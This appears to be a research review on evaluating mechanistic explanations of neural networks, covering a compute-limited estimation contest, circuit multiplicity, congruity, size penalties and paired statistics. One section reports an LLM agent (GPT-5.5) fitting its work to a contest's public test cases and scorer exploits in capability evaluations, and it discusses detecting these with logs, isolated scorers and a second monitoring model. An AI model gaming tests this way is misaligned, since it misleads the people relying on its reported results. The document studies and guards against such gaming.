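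The size of the networks partly explains this outcome. The errors of analytic methods build up with depth. Jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with sampling, using equal compute. With 64 neurons per layer, sampling became better before 24 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the analytic method stayed better until at least 48 layers. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were roughly equal.

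However, that comparison allowed only 512 runs at the Phase 1 width, while the contest's budget allows about 65,000. Additional runs reduce sampling error, but they don't improve a fixed analytic formula. The score favors a program that uses little compute by at most a factor of ten, which may not make up the difference. Trim_qewas found a similar effect in a hybrid, where the best weight for the analytic part fell to zero with 64 times the budget.

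In Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods based on cumulants. This is reasonable for a contest whose sponsor wants to develop such methods, but a mechanistic winner under these conditions would not show that these methods are generally better than sampling.

The census is limited because its author took part in the contest and used an LLM to help digest the reports, and because most teams that published nothing are missing. The comparisons above also rely on public scores. But the organisers' description of Phase 1 agrees with the result, and the gap between Team Puffi's two entries is far too large for a few unusual networks to explain.

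### What the contest leaves untested

Entrants can win the main prizes without explaining a learned mechanism, because the networks are untrained. They can even win by running the network on better-chosen inputs. The contest tests whether entrants can estimate averages with little compute, which may become useful for studying trained networks but is different from explaining what those networks learned.

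The Alignment Research Center (ARC) addresses part of this with another prize. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer \$10,000 in Phase 1 and \$20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding of the estimation problem, in ARC's judgement. ARC says it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by LLMs. Having people judge the quality that the numerical score cannot measure introduces some subjectivity, but the alternative would be to treat the lowest error as the best explanation.

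A test that uses trained networks could still be gamed. If the organisers trained all of them in a known way, entrants could train thousands of similar networks in advance and fit a program that predicts the answer from the weights. That program might do well on every new network from the same source without anyone understanding why. To prevent this, the organisers would have to include networks trained differently, or ask about interventions that entrants could not anticipate.

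### When the entrant is an AI agent

The contest encouraged entrants to use LLMs, partly to see how far LLMs could get by optimizing a clear numerical score. Optimizing a score can also lead an LLM to exploit any difference between the score and its purpose. According to the census, a participant called violeta documented GPT-5.5 fitting its work to the public test cases. A second LLM caught this in a check, and violeta then banned GPT-5.5 from generating test cases locally.

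One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it can happen without an agent intending to deceive anyone. An agent told to lower a number can do so directly by fitting the public cases, and a person who sees only the number improving may not notice.

The problem also affects measurements of the agents themselves. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. In a hypothetical case, an agent solves five of ten tasks honestly and passes two more by exploiting the scorer. Its success rate is 70% if evaluators count those two as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 62.5% (five of eight) if they exclude them.

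In a contest between explanations, an exploited case should count as a failure, since the entrant has not supplied what the test requires. Excluding such cases would let an agent raise its average by cheating on the hardest ones. To detect exploits, organisers should keep a record of the agent's actions. They should also run the scorer where the agent cannot read or alter it. A second model can search the records for suspicious behaviour, as in violeta's project, but people should check its findings before disqualifying anyone.

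## How should explanations that both pass be compared?

Two submissions can pass the same tests but describe different mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations.

Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They first ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the ones that always gave the right answer. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They also worked in the opposite direction. They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

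They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 labelled circuits in total. The search that started from formulas found 159 perfect maps, including some for each formula. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of maps from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

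### Why several explanations fit

A network with only two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the first computes $h_1 = a+b$, the second computes $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2(a+b)-1)$, and the output is $3h_1 - 2h_2$:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each neuron can be read as either an OR gate or an AND gate. It is an OR if we count every activation above zero as "true", and an AND if we count only its highest activation. Since XOR means "OR but not AND", we can call the first neuron OR and the second AND, or the reverse, and both labellings fit every ordinary input.

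An interchange intervention shows which explanation is right. We run the network on two zeros and replace $h_1$ with its value when one input is 1. The output becomes 3, which counts as "true", as we would expect if the first neuron computes OR. If it computed AND, the swap would leave the output "false".

Interventions don't always narrow the candidates to one explanation. In the larger network, all 159 maps had perfect IIA. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA does not require an explanation to account for every state of the network or to justify what it leaves out.

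Similar results have since appeared for language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one every time.

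However, this doesn't mean that the model contains two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit, the rest of the model preferred the right name only about 46% of the time, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are disproportionately important, or other parts of the model interfere. Training the selection of connections might also assemble a route that the model doesn't normally use.

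### Rivals, levels of detail and wording

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. For a scorer, it is more practical to check whether the explanations ever predict different results.

If two explanations never predict different results, then for the purposes of the test they differ only in wording, like the claims that a site in the adding network stores $a+b$ and that it stores $2(a+b)$. Other explanations differ in their level of detail. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds $a$ and $b$, then $c$" can both be true, but only the second predicts what happens when someone changes the stored sum. The claims that the site stores $a+b$ and that it stores $b+c$ are rivals because they predict different totals after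 such a change.

Two explanations can name different locations without being rivals. One layer may compute a value and the next may pass it on, so an author could correctly find it in both. Likewise, two circuits can each be enough for the same task. The explanations become rivals if each author claims that the network relies only on the circuit they found. The count of 45,543 labelled circuits therefore probably overstates the number of real disagreements.

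*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how to check whether different circuits do different things. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

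A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so the study included a control. It used small transformers trained to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the study's test detected the difference.

### One explanation or several

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond when several explanations pass. One is to accept them all, provided that each lets people predict or control the network, and the other is to add stricter criteria until only one remains. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

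How to compare two explanations that both pass depends on what people want to do with them. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that predicts them well, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about every route that can produce it.

Disagreement between explanations matters in official documentation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who made different but defensible choices would file the same description of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. A fixed program turned each of 7,561 circuits into a short statement. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. Another 28% produced a statement attributing it to a few components,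 mostly in late layers.

Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if nearly all defensible analyses agree on it, and even the loosest version requires 80% agreement. This is a sensible condition for a legal document, but agreement doesn't make a statement true, because the methods might all share a flaw. The study also covers only one model and one task.

### Interpretive equivalence

Researchers can also ask whether two networks work in the same way without first explaining either of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a March 2026 paper by Sun and Toneva, calls this interpretive equivalence. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that follows one also follows the other. For approximate equivalence, the paper measures the distance between the sets of networks $I_1$ and $I_2$ that follow each explanation:

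$$d = \max\left(\sup_{F \in I_1}\inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G \in I_2}\inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\right)$$

In words, we find the closest match in the other set for every network, and $d$ is the largest of these distances.

Nobody can list all such networks, so the paper estimates equivalence from samples:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse.
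3. Check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, then do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and let $s$ be the number of times a network was at least as close to its own variant.

The result, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. There are two comparisons per round, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If each is closer to its own variant 95% of the time, $s/n$ is 1.9 and congruity is 0.1.

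Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also detected partial similarity.

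On the Mary-and-John task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same mechanism. A better test would compare models from one family that are known to use different mechanisms.

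Congruity also depends on the level of detail, which researchers set by choosing which alterations count as unimportant. At the coarsest level, "the network gives the right answers" describes every successful network, so all of them would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence doesn't supply an explanation. Congruity could help contest organisers decide whether an explanation of a small model is likely to apply to a larger one, but they can't use it to choose between two submissions about the same network.

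### Standards for choosing

If two explanations are real rivals, the best evidence comes from interventions for which they predict different results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example with 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, which was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. This reduction would be expected whether the neurons carry information about the particular question or supply a constant signal that the model needs for every question.

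Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals. If the neurons carried information about the question, this should have changed the answer, but it had almost no effect. The typical activation was 2.53, and it typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. This result favours the explanation that the neurons supply a constant signal. More tests that set the activations to zero would not have favoured it, however many were run.

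The range of inputs an explanation covers also matters. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then his uncle (Scar). Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step's question often made the model answer with the intermediate name, Simba. The same neurons also worked on rephrasings of the question but had a much weaker effect on other two-step questions. An explanation based on them is therefore narrower than one that covers two-step questions in general. A scorer should compare the two on the inputs both are meant to cover, then report how much more the broader one covers.

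Even on one question, part of the group was often enough to reverse the model's preference. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it too. In these cases, a rule that favours small explanations could pick either subset and omit the fact that the other also works.

Organisers can also test explanations by what people can do with them. They could give each explanation to several engineers and ask them to stop the model from answering "Simba" without changing its other answers. This measures usefulness directly, but the result depends on the engineers' skill and applies to only one purpose.

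Explanations that differ in size are best compared by accuracy at equal size, or by size at equal accuracy. Mixing sizes can reverse a result. In Mahale's study, two discovered circuits of equal size gave different statements 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. When discovered and random circuits had the same mix of sizes, the rates were 73% and 68%. The discovered circuits then looked less consistent because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

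### The price of size

Often, neither size nor accuracy is equal. Suppose that a small explanation uses 2% of the network's connections and predicts 90% of the hidden cases correctly, while a large one uses 12% and predicts 95%. A scorer could subtract a penalty for size:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{size}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price, in points of accuracy, of each percentage point of size. The large explanation gains 5 points of accuracy for 10 points of size, so the two tie at $\lambda = 0.5$. The table adds two more invented explanations:

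| Explanation | Size | Accuracy | Score, $\lambda=0.2$ | Score, $\lambda=0.5$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 90% | 89.6 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Wasteful | 6% | 89% | 87.8 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Medium | 7% | 92% | 90.6 | 88.5 | 85.0 |
| Large | 12% | 95% | 92.6 | 89.0 | 83.0 |

The large explanation scores higher than the small one only if the penalty for size is low enough. The ranking also depends on the unit of size. If the scorer penalized each doubling instead of each percentage point, going from 2% to 12% would count as about 2.6 doublings, and the two explanations would tie at a penalty of 1.9 points per doubling.

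The wasteful explanation is both larger and less accurate than the small one, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. The other three form a frontier, meaning that none of them is both larger and less accurate than another. The medium explanation never gets the highest score under this formula, however heavily size is penalized, but it is the best choice for someone who can check at most 8% of the connections.

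Organisers should report the whole frontier if people will use the explanations for different purposes. A single score is defensible when its penalty for size comes from a known use, for example when a person must check every connection and the organisers know how much work that takes. A fixed size limit also works well, because entrants can then compete on accuracy alone. Surprise accounting and area measures over circuit size also produce a single number, but each has its own built-in way of penalising size.

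Researchers sometimes need to pick one circuit even when it isn't obvious how to weigh its size against how closely it matches the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 settings per model, plotted circuit size against the difference from the full model's predictions, and picked one setting from the frontier. It then checked the settings on either side. Circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but the measure of how well circuits transferred between groups changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, so the paper's main conclusion didn't depend much on the exact setting.

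### Paired differences

A lead in accuracy may also be due to chance. To check this, the scorer calculates the difference between the two explanations on each case and then averages:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - B_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two explanations' scores on case $i$, and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The difference is zero when both explanations are right or both are wrong.

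Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, only the large explanation is right on 60 and only the small one is right on 10, so the large one leads by 5 percentage points. The standard error is 0.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 6.6 points. If the two explanations' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 140 cases instead of 70, and the interval would widen to about 2.7 to 7.3 points.

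The scorer can then add the penalty for size without running a new test. In the first example, the large explanation is clearly better if the penalty is below about 0.34, and the small one is clearly better if it is above about 0.66. Between those values, 1,000 cases are too few to decide. If many cases come from the same sentence template, the scorer should first average the differences within each template.

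Comparing case by case can also reveal differences between explanations with the same average. If two circuits are each right on 60% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, one is right and the other wrong on 48% of cases. Similarly, Mahale found that pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015, which is hardly more agreement than chance would predict.

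That seems to contradict the evidence that different circuits share one mechanism. However, Mahale varied the method and its settings instead of the tokens, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, so many circuits barely performed the task. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the accurate circuits, which is stronger evidence against a shared mechanism, though circuits that are nearly always right make few mistakes to compare.

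### Could a scorer apply the principles of inference?

Hu and colleagues proposed five principles in November 2026 for moving from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism, plus a preliminary one about measurement. They don't turn them into a score, but a program could test some of them:

| Principle | What a program could do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how researchers measure | Repeat the test with several ablations and measures | Decide which measures are reasonable |
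| 1. The kind of part being studied is a hypothesis | Test whether single neurons, heads or larger groups predict best | Propose the alternatives |
| 2. Information that is present may not be used | Change the information and check later activations and outputs | Say what the information is |
| 3. A part that matters may have several possible roles | Run interventions on which the proposed roles disagree | State each role precisely |
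| 4. Separate roles don't show how parts work together | Ablate parts alone and in combination | Propose how the parts depend on each other |
| 5. Some features of a mechanism stay the same across conditions | Repeat the test on new inputs or networks | Decide which level of description is stable |

Principle 4 is easiest to see in an experiment on mice preparing a movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other. A scorer could similarly ablate two attention heads separately and then together, but only if the submitter specifies whether the heads are backups or successive steps.

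Principles 0, 2, 3 and 4 could therefore become fixed tests for any submission that makes precise predictions. Principles 1 and 5 are harder to automate because they may require the author to change what the explanation is about. For instance, if two training runs produce circuits with different heads but the same algorithm, the author should probably explain the algorithm instead of the heads. Hu and colleagues want researchers to return to the principles as evidence comes in, and explicitly reject using them as a static checklist. A contest could allow for this by giving authors their first-round results and scoring their revised explanations on new cases.
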